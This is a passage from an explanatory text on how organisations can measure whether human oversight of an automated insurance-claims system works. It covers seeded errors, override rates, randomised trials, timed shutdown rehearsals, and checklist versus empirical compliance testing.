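The last row assumes that the flagged claims still contain half of the errors. Combining better data with review works best, but the combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits. Review removes 800 errors on its own but only 475 once the data are better, because reviewers then have fewer mistakes to fix and more correct decisions that they might wrongly change.

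If the insurer kept improving its data, the same review would eventually do harm. By the break-even rule, these reviewers help only where the system is wrong on more than about 7.7% of the claims they see. The error rate among those claims would fall below that level once the system's overall error rate dropped to about 1.5%. The insurer would then have to flag fewer claims or find reviewers who make fewer false overrides.

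Better data may also remove the errors that were easiest to flag. If the flagged claims contained only a third of the 3,000 errors, reviewers would fix 600 and create 450, so 500 hours of work would remove a net 150 errors.

The work also falls at different times. Review takes 500 hours for every 100,000 claims, for as long as the insurer uses the system. If correcting the data took 2,500 hours, that would equal the time needed to review 500,000 claims. After that, correction would take less total time than review, not counting upkeep.

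These figures favour prevention slightly, but only because the example assumes that the data work succeeds. Amsterdam's correction looked successful on past applications and then failed on new ones. An insurer that plans to improve its data should keep its reviewers until it has measured a lower error rate in live use.

### When layers fail together

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that all current techniques for managing AI risks have flaws, but that layering them can give much stronger protection. The improvement depends on whether the layers miss the same problems.

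Suppose an automatic check catches 800 of 1,000 wrongful refusals, and a reviewer then looks at every refusal the check let through. In an earlier test on all 1,000 without the check, she caught 600. If her misses are unrelated to the check's, she will catch 60% of the remaining 200, and 80 wrongful refusals will reach customers. That is 8% of the original 1,000, the product of the two miss rates (20% × 40%).

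Suppose that she and the check rely on the same medical record, and both miss an error when it is wrong. In the test, she might have caught 580 of the 800 errors that the check also catches, but only 20 of the other 200. Her catch rate would still have been 60%, but 180 wrongful refusals would now reach customers instead of 80.

The insurer therefore needs to know the reviewer's catch rate on errors the check missed, which can't be worked out from her overall catch rate. If that rate is low, another reviewer with the same record will add little, and the insurer would do better to give the existing reviewer different evidence, such as the doctor's original letter.

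Layers can also fail together because of how people work. A surge in claims may overload reviewers on the same day that a faulty update causes more errors. Managers who want fewer payments may discourage reviewers and auditors from questioning refusals. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency brake could have been a second layer of protection alongside Uber's software, but it switched off whenever that software was driving.

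### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Many organisations know only the number of overrides, which can be the same for very different reviewers. For example, if two reviewers each see 1,000 claims, including 40 that the system got wrong, and each changes 50, their override counts are identical even if one corrects far more of the errors than the other.

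| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims changed | 50 | 50 |
| Errors fixed | 36 | 2 |
| Errors created | 14 | 48 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| False override rate | 1.5% | 5% |
| Errors left | 18 | 86 |

The careless reviewer does no better than someone who changes one claim in 20 at random, and more than doubles the number of errors. A manager who saw only the 5% override rate could not tell the two apart.

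Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 5% to 2%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. To find out which, the insurer needs cases where it knows the right answer.

### Hiding known errors among real cases

Many airports create such cases by projecting stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports do this to improve detection, because real threats are rare, and to identify screeners who miss too many. Many countries require it.

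An insurer could test its reviewers by giving them planted claims that the system appears to have wrongly refused. It would have to remove each planted claim before a payment or letter went out, and tell reviewers in advance that it uses such claims. If they caught 60 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. For one reviewer who saw 25 planted claims, the margin would be almost 20 points either way, so the test would measure the team's catch rate more precisely than hers.

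Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, since a bag may or may not contain a threat and a screener may or may not stop it. A screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect catch rate, and so would a reviewer who overrode every refusal. The insurer therefore also has to include claims that experts have confirmed the system decided correctly, and count how many of these the reviewers change.

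The share of seeded cases affects the result, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. A training day when half the claims are wrong will therefore probably overstate both the catch rate and the false override rate in ordinary work.

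Continually adding a few seeded cases to everyday work is better, because reviewers then face the same conditions in the test as on any other day. Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice the real ones. If a system makes 10 errors in 10,000 claims, adding 100 seeded errors makes errors about 11 times as common. Reviewers may also wrongly override more claims, so the insurer has to check that the benefit of catching more real errors outweighs the harm from extra wrong overrides.

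The method has two weaknesses. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. A reviewer may likewise learn to recognise a fake claim by its odd wording without getting better at spotting real errors. Seeded cases also contain only faults somebody has thought of, so old errors from the insurer's records are better test material than invented ones.

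A supervisor who watches for patterns needs a different test, because the fault can't be seen in any single claim. The insurer could replay an ordinary day on a copy of her dashboard, with one data feed broken or twice as many refusals for a small group of customers. It would then record whether she notices and how long it takes. The heart-sound experiment was a test of this kind.

### Second opinions and trials

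The blind second review that keeps bad labels out of training data can also find errors that nobody thought to seed, but it needs a large sample. At an error rate of 4%, 1,000 claims contain about 40 errors, enough to estimate the catch rate only to within about 15 points. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 2,300 claims, or 230 hours at six minutes per claim.

The second expert makes mistakes too. If she misjudges 5% of the 960 correct decisions, she will wrongly report 48 errors, which is more than the 40 real ones. A third expert should therefore settle each disagreement before anyone calculates a rate.

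With these verdicts, the insurer can compare the system's original decisions with the final ones and see whether review removed more errors than it added. It can do this without denying any customer a review. But the comparison omits other effects of having a reviewer. For example, customers wait longer, and engineers may take less care because they expect someone to catch their mistakes.

A randomised trial can measure some of these effects. The insurer could send half of its flagged claims to reviewers, let the system decide the rest, and have experts judge both sets. On the earlier figures, 20% of the decisions would be wrong without review and 12% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 325 claims in each group. The experts could check the unreviewed refusals before the letters go out, to limit the harm. A third group, in which people decide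 without the system, would show whether the insurer needs the system.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for such trials as part of the approval of every high-risk system. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. The final Act requires effective oversight but does not require a randomised trial.

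A provider that ran a trial before selling its system would learn whether oversight can work under the conditions it chose, but it could not know how many claims each buyer would give a reviewer. Each buyer therefore needs to run its own tests, even if the provider's results were good.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

None of these tests shows whether anyone can stop the system. For that, an organisation has to rehearse a shutdown and time each step.

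Suppose an insurer's system decides 125 claims an hour. At 10 a.m. a tester introduces a simulated fault on the supervisor's screen. She notices at noon, reaches a manager with the authority to stop the system at 3 p.m., and the system stops at 3.30. If the fault had been real, the system would have decided almost 700 claims before it stopped. More than half of those decisions would have come while she was trying to reach the manager, so letting her stop the system herself would do more good than a better alarm.

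The rehearsal should continue after the system stops. Queued letters may still go out, and a connected program may keep making payments. Staff need to decide some claims by hand, because they may have forgotten how or lost access to the records. The insurer can then compare the backlog with the number of people available to clear it. Somebody also has to decide when it is safe to restart, and on what evidence.

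A hospital can limit the danger to patients by rehearsing on a single ward or with recorded cases. Staff behave differently when they know they are being tested, so an occasional unannounced rehearsal is more informative, provided that someone in charge knows about it and can end it.

### Checklists, documents and evidence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether an organisation has met its legal oversight duties. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the overseers have been trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test measures whether they detect faulty outputs and intervene correctly.

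A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete one and still have overseers who catch nothing. Empirical tests give direct evidence, but they require expertise in psychology or user-study design, and small firms may not be able to afford them. The results also may not carry over to another workplace. Some duties lack a clear right answer to test against. Whether an overseer has prevented unfairness, for example, can depend on the definition used, and Smart Check succeeded by one definition and failed by another.

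Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, using a test where the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. For example, it can confirm that a stop button exists without showing whether anyone would press it. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the possible harm. A hospital should test the people who oversee its sepsis alarm even if every item on the checklist is met, while a checklist may be enough for a tool that sorts office mail.

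They also leave open how often to repeat the tests. An update to the system, a change of staff or a new type of case can make old results unreliable, so each is a good reason to test again. Seeded cases that run all year can reveal a decline between the larger tests.

Before testing oversight, an organisation has to write down who should do what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template with three parts. The first describes the work itself: the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The second describes the oversight of that work, including the overseers' skills and authority, the tools they use and how those tools can fail. The third sets out how overseers monitor the system, assess a risk, decide what to do and intervene. The organisation fills in the second and third parts separately for single outputs, for patterns across outputs and for compliance.

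The team tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. A completed template describes only what should happen, but an organisation can turn its entries into tests.

| Entry in an insurer's template | How to test it |
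|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise wrongful refusals | Seed past errors among their claims, along with confirmed correct decisions |
| The safety officer watches refusal rates by group | Replay a day on which refusals double for one small group |
| Reviewers report repeated faults to the safety officer | Seed the same fault in several reviewers' claims and see whether a report arrives |
| The supervisor can stop the system within 30 minutes | Run an unannounced rehearsal and time each step |
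| Staff can decide urgent claims by hand | Have them decide a day's urgent claims without the system |
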